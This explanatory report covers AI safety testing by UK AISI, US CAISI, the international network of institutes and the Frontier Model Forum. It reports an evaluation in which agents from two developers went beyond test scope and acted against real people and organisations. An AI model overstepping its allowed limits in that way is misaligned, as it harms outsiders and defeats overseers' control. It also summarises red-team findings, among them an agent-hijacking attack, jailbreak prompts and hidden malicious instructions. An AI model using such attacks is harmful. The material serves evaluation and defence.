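In 2025 OpenAI gave the British testers much more access than customers get. According to CyberScoop, they received test models with the guardrails removed and unreleased prototypes of OpenAI's safeguards. VentureBeat reported that they also had access to the internal reasoning of ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks for users.

| Access | What testers can learn | What they still cannot tell |
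|---|---|---|
| Public interface | What an ordinary user can get from the product | Whether a refusal hides dangerous knowledge |
| Model with reduced safeguards | What the model can do when it does not refuse | How well the real safeguards would hold |
| Prototype safeguards | Where protections fail, while there is time to change them | Whether the released version has the same weaknesses |
| Internal reasoning | Why the model refused, failed or succeeded | Anything the model does not write down |

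Suppose a model refuses all 100 dangerous requests that testers send through the public interface. If a version without safeguards gives useful answers to 60 of the same requests, the model's safety depends heavily on the safeguards. If it answers only two, a failure of the safeguards would matter much less. Testers who see only the version without safeguards can measure the danger, but not how much of it would reach the public.

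A model's internal reasoning is most useful when the model fails, because the final answer alone may not show why. A model that doesn't break into a practice network may lack the skill, may have misunderstood the task, or may have decided not to try, and a developer would draw very different conclusions from each.

The time testers get matters as much as the version they test. Suppose a safeguard fails once in every 200 attempts of a certain kind. Testers with time for 300 independent attempts would have about a 22% chance of seeing no failure (0.995³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.22). They could then truthfully report that they found no weakness, even though a user who made 1,000 attempts would have a better than 99% chance of getting through. Real testers also learn from each failed attempt, so an extra week can help more than this calculation implies.

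Another drawback of a single session is that testers may approve a version nobody ever uses, because developers keep changing a model until its release and sometimes afterwards. UK AISI partly avoided this by working with OpenAI on a weekly cycle from May 2025, according to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025). Regular sessions let a developer change a safeguard and have the testers attack it again, which a single test just before launch does not allow.

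### From a finding to a fix

The British work concentrated on biological misuse and covered both ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. The institute found more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 before its release. The American testers looked at the security of ChatGPT Agent, which can act for its user on other websites. An attacker who takes control of it may be able to do the same.

CAISI found two previously unknown flaws. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI's engineers at first thought that other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. The researchers then demonstrated an attack that took over another user's agent about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

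The outside testers were useful because they gave a working demonstration of the flaws. The developer had known about the flaws but judged them harmless until then. A written list of possible weaknesses might have had much less effect.

Most of this account comes from OpenAI and NIST, and it makes both look good. *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives OpenAI's version of events, and NIST credited CAISI's work with concrete security improvements at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Some problems also take longer to fix than this one did. Engineers can sometimes correct a software flaw in a day, but if a model knows too much about pathogens, the developer may have to retrain it or build new safeguards. CAISI also had no power to require a fix. If OpenAI had kept to its first view, the testers could have complained or told other parts of the government.

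Evaluators from several agencies can take part in CAISI's tests and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that CAISI convenes. Some tests take place in classified settings, where testers can use secret knowledge of how foreign intelligence services or criminals operate. This makes the tests more realistic but the results harder to share, possibly even with the engineers who would have to fix the problem, if they lack clearance.

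### What the public gets to see

In late 2024 the American and British institutes published joint pre-deployment evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. UK AISI still lists both evaluations. Reports like these, which name the models tested, let readers see which tasks the testers chose and how the models did on them.

CAISI's more recent model reports, those that NIST lists from 2026, all cover Chinese models: DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. One of these reports, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), was joint work with UK AISI. The developers release the weights, the numbers that make a model work, so anyone with enough computing power can run these models. Outsiders can therefore check the government's findings about them much more easily than its findings about American models, most of which it does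 not publish.

This may be partly deliberate. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that White House officials told CAISI in June 2026 to pause its public reports on model reviews but continue testing internally. The pause was to last while the government carried out a new executive order. CAISI published assessments of Chinese models later that summer, so either the pause was short or it did not apply to those assessments.

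Britain publishes somewhat more. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* combined two years of test results to show how capabilities were changing, and the institute's December 2026 research on monitoring included a pre-release test of Claude Mythos 5.2. Combined trends help a government judge how fast the danger is growing, but they are less useful for judging whether a particular company was right to release a particular model.

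Most of what the public knows about the government's test of ChatGPT Agent comes from its developer, OpenAI. A company can leave out embarrassing failures, and readers have no independent report to compare with its account.

### When a test causes harm

A model with fewer safeguards is better for testing but also more dangerous. On 25 July 2026, UK AISI began a routine cybersecurity evaluation on practice networks that imitate real ones. According to OpenAI, UK AISI told it on 3 August that models from OpenAI and another developer had in some cases gone beyond the scope of the test. The other developer was Anthropic, and this was the evaluation in which Mythos 5 attacked outsiders. UK AISI described the agents' behaviour as sustained action against real people and organisations.

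The warning to OpenAI came nine days after the evaluation began. OpenAI has since called for clearer ways to notify developers of incidents, better monitoring and agreed conditions for stopping a test. MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) reported that UK AISI changed its evaluation protocols. Later in the year, NIST released key practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of AI. The British case may have helped prompt them, and it shows how experience from confidential testing can lead to public guidance, since a rule that testers must be able to stop an attack can be written without knowing which attack a model attempted.

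### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order behind the reported pause, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June 2026. It shifted American testing for cyber danger towards the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers intelligence from foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. The law firm Ropes & Gray called this significant because it puts an intelligence agency in the lead on evaluating commercial AI.

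The process has several steps:

1. A group of agencies led by the NSA develops a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities and sets a threshold on it.
2. A developer that wants to take part asks the government whether a model under development reaches the threshold.
3. The NSA director decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology assistant and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). A model that qualifies becomes a "covered frontier model".
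4. The developer gives the government access to that model for up to 30 days.
5. "Trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, get early access. The government and the developer choose them together.

The 30 days come before the trusted partners get the model. News reports often describe them as 30 days before general release, but the public may wait longer if the partners then have a period of their own. An earlier draft gave the government 90 days, according to Gizmodo. A month is enough to run a benchmark many times, but it may be too short to study a model that can work for days on one task, especially if the testers want to retest the model after the developer fixes a problem.

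The order's process covers only cyber capabilities. CAISI is still responsible for testing for biological and chemical dangers, and NIST describes it as leading unclassified evaluations. The responsibilities overlap somewhat, since CAISI's duties include cybersecurity and its agreements allow classified testing. Some officials believed the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, according to people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal.

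Agencies had until 1 August to finish the benchmark and the framework for voluntary access. A White House official said that the framework was complete by its deadline and that talks on the next steps had begun (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The White House did not release the document, the metrics or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It had still not published the framework on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

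A developer may therefore not know in advance whether its model will qualify, and outsiders have had no chance to comment on the criteria. Ropes & Gray raised both points soon after the order and warned that foreign developers might hesitate to submit models to an American intelligence agency. The Congressional Research Service was more concerned that major developers might decline to take part, that officials might define covered models too narrowly, or that the review might be too short to find the risks. It added that a government store of sensitive details about models would be an attractive target, and that the order came with no new money.

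### Voluntary testing under pressure

Companies are formally free to refuse. Section 3 of the order rules out using it to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. That clause limits only what officials can do under section 3. The government has other powers over AI companies, and it had used one by late June. Anthropic revoked access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models because of a Commerce Department directive, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

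Axios also reported that the administration had asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model while the government worked out its testing framework. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the company would accept a limited rollout, but that this was not its preferred long-term arrangement. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) cited CNBC reporting that lists of early-access partners needed government approval, though officials still called participation voluntary.

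A company that has watched a competitor withdraw two models under a government directive will probably think carefully before it declines a voluntary test. This pressure may make the tests more thorough, since developers have more reason to hand over what the testers ask for. But it also makes a company's participation weaker evidence that it thinks the tests are sound. Ropes & Gray expected milder pressure, with companies risking their reputations if they stayed outside a widely used voluntary scheme and participation gradually becoming the normal standard of care.

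### Who tests first

On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the United States had reviewed them. Politico cited a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The stated aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models.

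That is a reasonable concern if a model can find weaknesses in software that the American government uses. Each extra organisation with early access gives thieves another place to steal the model or its findings. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a simpler explanation: "Because they're American companies". By that reasoning, the United States would go first even if British security were perfect.

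UK AISI needs developers' consent to test their models, so it could do little when Anthropic did not submit one. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute, so the institute's access may already have been weakening.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request, so developers could again give UK AISI early access without getting into trouble with Washington. Reuters relayed the report, and The Straits Times published the Reuters account as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Neither the president's representatives nor the two companies immediately responded to Reuters, so the public evidence for both the request and the reversal rests largely on unnamed sources. The British test of Mythos 5.2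 before its release in November is consistent with the reversal.

Even a short delay could have mattered. If the Americans took their full 30 days and the company then released the model promptly, the British might have had only a few days for work that took months in 2025. Testers who start last can still find a weakness, but the developer has less time to fix it and more reason to argue for going ahead with the launch.

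### Secret tests and public standards

OpenAI argues that testing partnerships help develop practices that others can later standardise. NIST's draft guidance on benchmarks offers some support for this, since it draws on CAISI's evaluations of frontier models. According to NIST, CAISI also has an agreement to support AI evaluation when federal agencies buy AI. Federal purchasing could therefore give companies a commercial reason to follow a testing method before any standards committee has approved it.

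Outside scientists, however, cannot repeat a secret test of an unreleased model, because they have neither the tasks nor the model. They can read general advice based on the testers' experience but cannot check whether that experience supports it.

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu makes the related objection that under the executive order, the NSA director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, and no qualified outsider can catch a mistake. Suppose the agency designates any model that completes at least half of its hacking tasks. A new model completes 40% because the testers gave it poor tools, but would have completed 60% with good ones. The model escapes designation, and no outsider can see that the test was too weak. An error in the other direction could hold back a harmless product.

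Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint independent assessors from among the federally funded research and development centres. These centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, do long-term technical work for the government. They already have secure buildings and suitable staff, and they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The proposal is based on FedRAMP, the federal programme for cloud services, in which outside assessors examine a service before officials authorise its use.

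In the second part of the proposal, Liu wants NIST to consult the NSA and CISA and then publish criteria for trusted partners based on what each organisation does. Currently, an electricity company that doesn't get early access has no public rule to appeal to, while a competitor with access could start finding and fixing its own weaknesses sooner.

Publishing the criteria for partners would reveal little that an attacker could use, so this part of the proposal seems easy to defend. The use of assessors is harder to defend. They would add time to a review that lasts at most 30 days, although Liu considers this manageable because the centres already work under government contracts. They would be independent of the AI companies but less independent of the government, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose them. They would probably be good at finding technical errors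 but less able to resist pressure from their sponsor.

Even so, there are good reasons to keep much of the testing secret. A detailed report on a successful attack can show others how to repeat it, particularly if other companies have the same weakness. Tests may also use classified information about threats. Developers are more likely to hand over versions of their models without safeguards if they trust the government to protect trade secrets, and the order provides for confidentiality and the protection of intellectual property.

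Secrecy also helps keep test questions from leaking, which would make the results less reliable. Max Fenkell, who runs policy at Scale AI, gave FedScoop this reason for governments to have their own tests, and Scale keeps the data behind DualChem from the models. Scale has a commercial interest in the argument because it hopes to build many more such tests for the government, but leaked questions are a real problem. If the threshold were public, a developer could also tune a model to score just below it.

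None of these reasons requires the government to hide everything. It could publish the kinds of skill it tests, how much time and computing power it gives a model, how it measures uncertainty and who reviews the results, while keeping the tasks and successful attacks secret. It could also keep the exact threshold secret if independent assessors could examine it. OpenAI would find it hard to object, because it has already called for third-party assessments to disclose much of this information about their methods.

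Testers could also replicate one another's work without publishing it. CAISI and UK AISI could examine the same unreleased model separately and then compare results, though outsiders would have to take the replication on trust. Both institutes would need early access and enough time.

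## How national institutes agree on common methods

Testers can replicate one another's work only if they test in much the same way, which is hard to do. In autumn 2024, three government institutes gave the same model the same school maths problems, and their scores differed by more than five percentage points, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. The difference came from how the institutes ran the test.

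The Network exists largely to find and remove such differences. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each sends an AI institute or a government office with a similar job. The members describe themselves as "technical organisations" in their mission statement, and the Network has no power to make developers hand over models or follow its advice. The American and British institutes have their own agreements with developers, but belonging to the Network doesn't give the other members access to unreleased models.

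The members work mainly through joint exercises. One or two institutes lead, and others contribute translations, test runs or analysis. They all compare results and try to explain the differences, then discuss which lessons they can agree on. Britain became coordinator in December 2025 and helps to shape this work in that role, according to the UK government.

### One model, three institutes

In the 2024 pilot, just before the Network's founding meeting in San Francisco, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model whose weights anyone can download. They wanted to learn about joint testing more than about the model, so they used public benchmarks that they knew were probably saturated. These included GSM8K, a set of maths problems, and SQuAD2.0, a reading comprehension test with some questions that the text does not answer, to see whether the model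 makes something up.

| Institute | GSM8K (% correct) | SQuAD2.0 (F1 score) | Prompt for SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, later 96.2 | 77.5 | Four examples, basic instructions |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | No examples, basic instructions |
| United States | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | No examples, detailed instructions, written reasoning |

For the maths problems, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. When they shared their code and logs, they found that they had set different output length limits and used different rules for picking out the final answer. A model that reaches the limit before it states its answer can appear unable to solve the problem. Singapore's score rose by more than six points after the institutes corrected these differences.

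The gap in reading scores, by contrast, arose because the American institute had spent more time improving its prompt. Its score was 9.4 points higher than the British one. Both institutes reported margins of error of less than half a point because they had not included the effect of choosing a different prompt, so a reader who saw only one of the scores would have trusted it far too much.

Both scores could be right, since one measures how the model performs with simple instructions and the other how it performs with careful ones. The institutes found it more informative to report a range of scores for different prompting strategies. They also discussed preregistration, in which testers agree on their methods before collecting data.

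The American institute also tested Llama in 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages with little training data, such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the test's worked examples were all in English, which may have widened the gap. The Network studied languages more closely in its next exercise.

### Ten languages and two kinds of grader

For the Paris summit in February 2025, the Network examined whether a model's safeguards work as well in other languages as in English, and whether another model can grade the answers reliably. It tested two models with downloadable weights, Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral AI, and Google's Gemma 2 (27B). The tests covered Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026)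 gives the full results.

Members translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules). Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages, while Australia and Japan repeated them in Mandarin and Japanese on their own systems. A third model graded the answers, and then people at the institutes did too.

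The human graders found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's, but the report does not say which model got which score. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, though within about 10–15% of the English results. Jailbreaking prompts got past the safeguards most often. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models gave acceptable answers to only about half of them. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in their best other language.

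The automated grader disagreed with the human graders on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages:

| Language | Disagreement between automated and human graders |
|---|---|
| Korean | 6.7% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 10.6% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Japanese | 18.9% |

Most often, the model had given a warning and then helped anyway. One prompt asked about running a DNA test on a named man's hair. The model explained what condition the hair had to be in and suggested consulting a lawyer. The automated grader accepted the answer because of the warning, but the human grader rejected it because so much detail seemed to encourage the test. If all the disagreements in Japanese had been of this kind, an automated score of 90% would have meant a human score of 71%.

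The human graders were not fully reliable either. Most languages had only a few graders, and some graded the same answer differently when they saw it again. Translation also caused problems. For example, Canada's institute judged the Cantonese answers by Canadian law, under which the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* expired in 2016, so a prompt about infringing it was no longer a valid test.

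Britain led a separate cybersecurity strand. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), it ran Mistral Large on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking tasks, and on 13,000 prompts from an internal French benchmark, with ten attempts at each. Japan and South Korea supplied translations. The summary gives no scores but reports that members saved time by agreeing on prompts beforehand and using the same software, Britain's Inspect. It also warns against treating either strand's results as evidence that a model is unsafe or fit for release.

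### Agents that leak, defraud and hack

The July 2025 exercise, the largest the Network had run, was about AI agents. One strand covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the other covered hacking (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*). The United States was not among the listed participants, although the hacking strand used a version of Cybench that CAISI had created.

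Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks. It tested a larger closed model and a smaller open one, both anonymous, on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. It dropped Cantonese and Malay from the Paris languages and added Hindi. The agents used simulated tools, so they could not harm anyone. Some tasks were openly criminal, and the agent passed only if it refused. In others, a file or web page contained a hidden malicious instruction, which the agent had to ignore. The rest were innocent but easy to get wrong, such as posting tweets from a file in which one tweet contained a password.

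The closed model passed about 46% of the tasks on average and the open one about 23%. These rates were much lower than in the Paris exercise, though the models and tasks differed. The rates also don't measure safety alone, because an agent that couldn't use its tools failed the innocent tasks even if it did nothing dangerous. In English, about 30% of the innocent tasks ended in execution failures.

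A model could also look safer because it lacked skill. On tasks about sensitive information, the open model's pass rate was 8 points higher in Farsi than in English. The Canadian institute suspected that the model was worse at following malicious instructions in Farsi, and expected models to become less safe in Farsi as their command of it improved. The French institute concluded that a single pass rate for such different tasks was extremely difficult to interpret.

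Small differences in pass rate between languages mean little. With 156 tasks and one run, a pass rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 8 points either side, even if the tasks are independent.

The automated graders disagreed with the human graders more often than in Paris. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, one disagreed about 23% of the time on average and the other about 28%. They were too lenient for most languages. One grader identified that an agent had begun a harmful task but still recorded an "outright refusal". Part of the increase may come from a better method, though. After feedback on the Paris exercise, Singapore had moved the automated grades off the main sheet so they would not influence the human graders.

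UK AISI led the hacking strand. With Australia and the EU's AI Office, it ran two open models, E and F, on Cybench and on 79 tasks from another benchmark, Intercode. Other members helped analyse the results. The testers varied one setting at a time to see what affected the score. In one set of runs, Model E solved about 68% of the Intercode tasks and Model F about 57%, but both scored only about 10% on Cybench. Changing the prompt or removing a tool had no significant effect, partly because the agents found ways round a missing tool.

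Model E often ran out of tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, but doubling its token budget to 5 million barely helped because it tended to repeat failed plans. More capable models may make better use of a larger budget. The Network's 2026 guidance cites other UK AISI research in which larger budgets raised success rates on cyber tasks.

Seah and colleagues also found faults in the tests. A keyword search flagged possible problems with the test environment, such as missing files, in 40% of Model F's failed Intercode attempts and 13% of Model E's. The instructions for one task were to use "encrypt.txt", but the file was called "encrypt.py", and four out of ten attempts failed as a result. A more capable agent might have worked out what was wrong, but such faults can make a model look less dangerous than it is.

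Testing a model only once on each task can also be misleading. Model F had mixed results on 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks, solving them on some attempts and failing on others. Since an attacker may need to succeed only once, the report suggests that future exercises also measure whether a model succeeds at least once in several tries.

The report contradicts itself on temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. Its detailed analysis found that higher temperatures made Model E worse and hardly affected Model F. The list of key findings swaps the two models, as does UK AISI's shorter summary. The recommendation to check settings separately for each model still makes sense, but anyone who relied on the summary would draw the wrong conclusion about both models.

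### Whether the developers took part

Nothing in the published accounts suggests that Meta, Mistral AI or Google helped to run the exercises or gave the testers special access. In the 2024 and Paris exercises, the testers used downloadable models. The agent exercise used two closed models, one tested and one used as a grader, but the Network has not named their developers or described the terms of access.

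According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), Australia drew on researchers from two smaller companies, Harmony Intelligence and Mileva Security Labs, and from research institutes. It used the same organisations for the agent exercise.

Larger companies influenced the exercises through their public benchmarks. All 251 jailbreaking prompts in the Paris exercise came from a set developed by Meta, and 18 of the fraud tasks in the agent exercise came from a benchmark published by Scale AI. The companies didn't need to attend the Network's meetings to have this influence, because members had too few suitable tests and used what was available, although they adapted much of it.

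Because the exercises used downloadable models, members needed nobody's permission and other researchers can repeat the work. But the exercises gave members no practice in examining an unfinished model under a deadline with the developer's help, which is the hardest part of testing before release.

### From San Diego to Seoul

In December 2025, CAISI hosted the Network's members in San Diego, alongside the NeurIPS research conference. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) reports that representatives of industry and other technical organisations attended, but does not name them.

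The Network published the results in February 2026. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points of agreement. Evaluators should:

- set clear objectives;
- make their methods transparent and repeatable;
- decide whether they want to measure a model's best or its typical performance;
- check the quality of their work, for example by reading transcripts;
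- describe each evaluation separately;
- explain the main findings to non-specialists;
- make results valid and state the uncertainty;
- consider different languages and cultures.

Few would object to any of these, so the five open questions are more informative about the state of the field. Members and industry representatives had not settled what evaluators should do first when money is short, how much they should disclose, how flexible report templates should be, or how to test a whole AI system instead of just the model inside it. They also had not agreed whether evaluations should use "risk models", which explain how the thing being measured could lead to real harm. Without such an explanation, testers can measure an ability precisely and still not know whether it is dangerous.

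NIST said the emerging consensus reflected many of CAISI's efforts, including AI 800-2, its draft on automated benchmarks. NIST had released that draft two weeks before the list of agreements came out. It also said CAISI would continue to advocate for American interests in the Network. Any member would probably advocate for its own interests, but a country that brings a detailed draft to the discussion has an advantage over those that don't.

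The members met again in Seoul in July 2026, alongside another research conference, with industry leaders and civil society groups, according to UK AISI. The Network finished its first best-practice document at about the same time. Individual institutes also published essays answering some of the open questions, though these are not agreed positions of the Network. Canada's institute argued for as much transparency as possible, except about sensitive details such as datasets on chemical and biological hazards. France's institute advised evaluators with limited resources to begin by asking what decision their results would inform, and to run light tests before deeper ones. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole systems.

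South Korea's institute also helped organise the Ministry of Science and ICT's public *Seoul Forum on AI Safety & Security* that month. Microsoft and Google were among the forum's partners, but this does not show that either company attended the Network's own meeting.

### What the document tells evaluators to do

The Network's document is for third-party evaluators, especially new ones, who use existing tests with automated grading. It takes them through the work in order:

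1. Decide why the evaluation is needed and exactly what it should measure.
2. Survey the available benchmarks, inspect their questions and choose ones of suitable difficulty.
3. Design the procedure and experiment with prompts and settings to draw out the model's abilities.
4. Write the code and label each version.
5. Start with small runs, keep full logs and only then run the whole test.
6. Look for bugs, cheating and signs that the model has recognised the test.

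Its most specific advice on experimenting with prompts is that evaluators should divide the questions into three separate sets. They should use two to five questions to explore, about 70–80% to tune the prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% only for the final score, so that a lucky choice of prompt does not inflate that score.

Setting questions aside for tuning makes the final score on a small benchmark much less precise. If only 20 to 30 of 100 questions are left for that score, a result of 80% has a margin of roughly 14 to 18 points either side. The document describes the percentages as a rule of thumb and adds that a very large benchmark would not need so many questions for tuning. It also advises evaluators to calculate how many questions they need, which may rule out many small benchmarks.

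Another piece of advice is that evaluators should check that their early results roughly match the developer's scores or other published ones, and investigate large differences, because the way a provider runs a model can make it perform badly. This is a sensible way to find bugs, but evaluators may look hard for errors only when their results disagree with the developer's, which would gradually pull independent results towards the company's. They could avoid this by also checking a sample of the results that match.

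In line with the lessons of the joint exercises, the document recommends that evaluators record their settings, check automated graders against human judgment and read transcripts of failed runs. But it doesn't cite the reports on the exercises. It also has no steps for testing in several languages, even though the Network had spent two exercises on the subject and listed it among its points of agreement.

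The influence of AI 800-2 is much easier to see. The Network's first common guidance refers to this NIST draft about ten times, often for further detail, and takes its three design principles from it: comparability, external validity and cost control. The guidance also draws on documents from Britain and Singapore. If NIST substantially changes AI 800-2 before finalizing it, the Network's members will have to revise their guidance or leave the two documents inconsistent.

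### What it leaves out

The document openly excludes several kinds of testing, and they include most of the ones that matter for the gravest dangers.

| Danger | What a government would need to know | What the document covers |
|---|---|---|
| Biological or chemical weapons | Whether the model helps people do more than they could without it, and whether its safeguards hold | Neither human uplift studies nor safeguard testing |
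| Hacking | What an agent can achieve in a long attack | Some practices that also apply to agents, but not how to build their tools or isolate them safely |
| Loss of human control | Whether the model tends to deceive people or resist being shut down | No tests of behavioural tendencies |

The document also leaves out assessments of expert skill, advice on building new tests, and the interpretation of results. An evaluator could follow every step and produce a reliable score for a model's knowledge of chemistry, but the document would not help them decide whether that score was alarming.

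There are practical reasons for starting with the simplest tests, since new evaluators will probably run automated benchmarks first and much of the harder work has no settled method. The document refers readers to guidance from other organisations, such as the research institutes RAND and METR, for uplift studies and agents, but not for safeguard testing or tests of behavioural tendencies. The Network has said it will work on agents next, but it could reasonably have included some provisional advice, because it has already studied both safeguards and agents in joint exercises.

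For now, following this guidance is weak evidence that a model is safe. It mainly shows that someone measured certain abilities carefully. The guidance's most important omission may be how to interpret the results, because a government must eventually decide what score should worry it, and the members have not published a common answer.

### How much companies influenced the text

Industry representatives attended both meetings, and UK AISI says the open questions came from discussions between members and the AI industry, so the companies had a chance to shape the agenda. The document lists no authors and credits no company with a contribution, and the Network does not appear to have published attendance lists, minutes or earlier drafts. People outside the process therefore cannot tell whether a company asked for a particular sentence or had one removed.

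Companies' indirect influence through AI 800-2 is easier to trace, because CAISI's work with American developers helped shape the draft that the Network built on. The Network used the January version, which predates companies' public comments. Companies can also exert influence through research, and the bibliography includes papers on making AI evaluation more scientific led by Hanna Wallach of Microsoft and Laura Weidinger of Google DeepMind. Anyone can read and criticise those papers, which is harder to do with remarks made in a closed workshop.

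There is no public evidence that companies asked for the exclusions, and the lack of settled methods would explain them equally well. The exclusions might suit developers by sparing them common tests of how well their safeguards hold and how their models tend to behave, but some of the advice is inconvenient for them. For example, one recommendation is that evaluators record whether safeguards were switched on and how the provider ran the model, which would make a flattering score easier to challenge.

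## How industry groups write testing practice

Companies write an industry group's text themselves, whereas the Network consults them and then publishes its own. The group's text matters only if members follow it or other people borrow from it. Rivals still have good reasons to take part, because each has run tests for dangerous capabilities that the others could learn from, and a practice shared by six firms is easier to defend to a regulator than one used by a single firm.

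### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* still lists only those six members, so xAI and the Chinese developers were outside it. Applicants must show that they can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, have a track record of safety and intend to contribute. Each member company has a board seat, and at least four of the six directors work in policy or public affairs.

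The Forum calls itself "industry-supported", though its published accounts do not show what each member pays. Its revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, less than a third of CAISI's budget. That is enough to organise meetings and write papers, but not to do much testing of frontier models.

The Forum's work on biology is an example of how rival firms agree on a common text. Experts from inside and outside the member firms met regularly to discuss how someone might misuse a model, how to test for that risk and which safeguards would help. The Forum then published three briefs: a classification of biological safety tests, a scheme for deciding which results to make public, and a description of when a model needs further assessment or stronger safeguards. It presents the third as emerging industry consensus. The annual report does not name the attendees or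 mention any disagreement, so outsiders cannot tell how much the firms compromised to reach that consensus.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* lists 18 issue briefs and five technical reports published by the end of July 2026. One brief from that month covers multilingual tests for weapons and cyber risks, which the Network's guidance, completed at about the same time, does not cover. The Forum also comments on government drafts, including NIST's outline of a testing standard.

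The Forum also controls some research money. The AI Safety Fund, a $12 million programme that began in late 2023, is financed by the four founding companies and philanthropists. An outside body, the Meridian Institute, ran the fund at first, but the Forum took over when the institute announced in June 2025 that it was closing. An association of AI developers now manages grants for research into the dangers of its members' products, which is awkward even if it chooses the projects well.

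The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second. One result is the Virology Capabilities Test, which the non-profit SecureBio developed. Its 322 questions, some with photographs or microscope images, test whether a model can help solve practical problems in virus research. Safety teams, regulators and academic researchers can use it. The test is probably more useful than another paper on good practice, because a company's model can get an alarming score on it.

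### Three ways to test for a dangerous capability

The Frontier Model Forum's main guidance on testing is *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025). It covers tests of whether a model could contribute to severe harm, such as a biological attack, but not tests of safeguards. The Forum describes three kinds of assessment, each more realistic and more expensive than the one before.

| Assessment | What testers want to know | Time needed | A major weakness |
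|---|---|---|---|
| Relative capability | Whether the model is weaker than, or similar to, one already judged safe | Days | Benchmark scores relate only indirectly to harm |
| Bottleneck | Whether it can overcome an obstacle that stops people causing severe harm | A few days to a couple of weeks | Experts may have chosen the wrong obstacle |
| Threat simulation | Whether it makes a realistic attack more likely to succeed | Longer | Too expensive to repeat for every model |

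A relative assessment is the easiest way to clear a new model. If the new model scores consistently below an older model that was safe without special safeguards, the company can treat it as safe too. If it is about as capable as a model that needed safeguards, it needs the same ones.

The Forum accepts that a company may skip deeper tests when a new model is slightly better than the old one and both are far from a dangerous level. But small gains can add up. If a company permits a gain of three points on a biology benchmark without further testing, and always compares a model with the one before it, the score could rise by 15 points over five models with no thorough assessment. The Forum notes that many developers decide in advance how large an increase, or how long a period, will trigger a fuller assessment. This solves the problem only if they measure the increase from the last model they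 examined thoroughly.

In a bottleneck assessment, experts first identify what currently prevents an attack. A beginner trying to make a biological weapon, for example, might lack practical laboratory skill. Testers then assess whether the model can supply that skill, often by comparing its performance with that of human specialists. The Forum suggests expert performance, especially at PhD level, as a natural threshold for ruling out risk. It acknowledges that this assumes a novice who remains well below expert level isn't dangerous enough to matter. That assumption may be wrong if a great many novices have access to the model.

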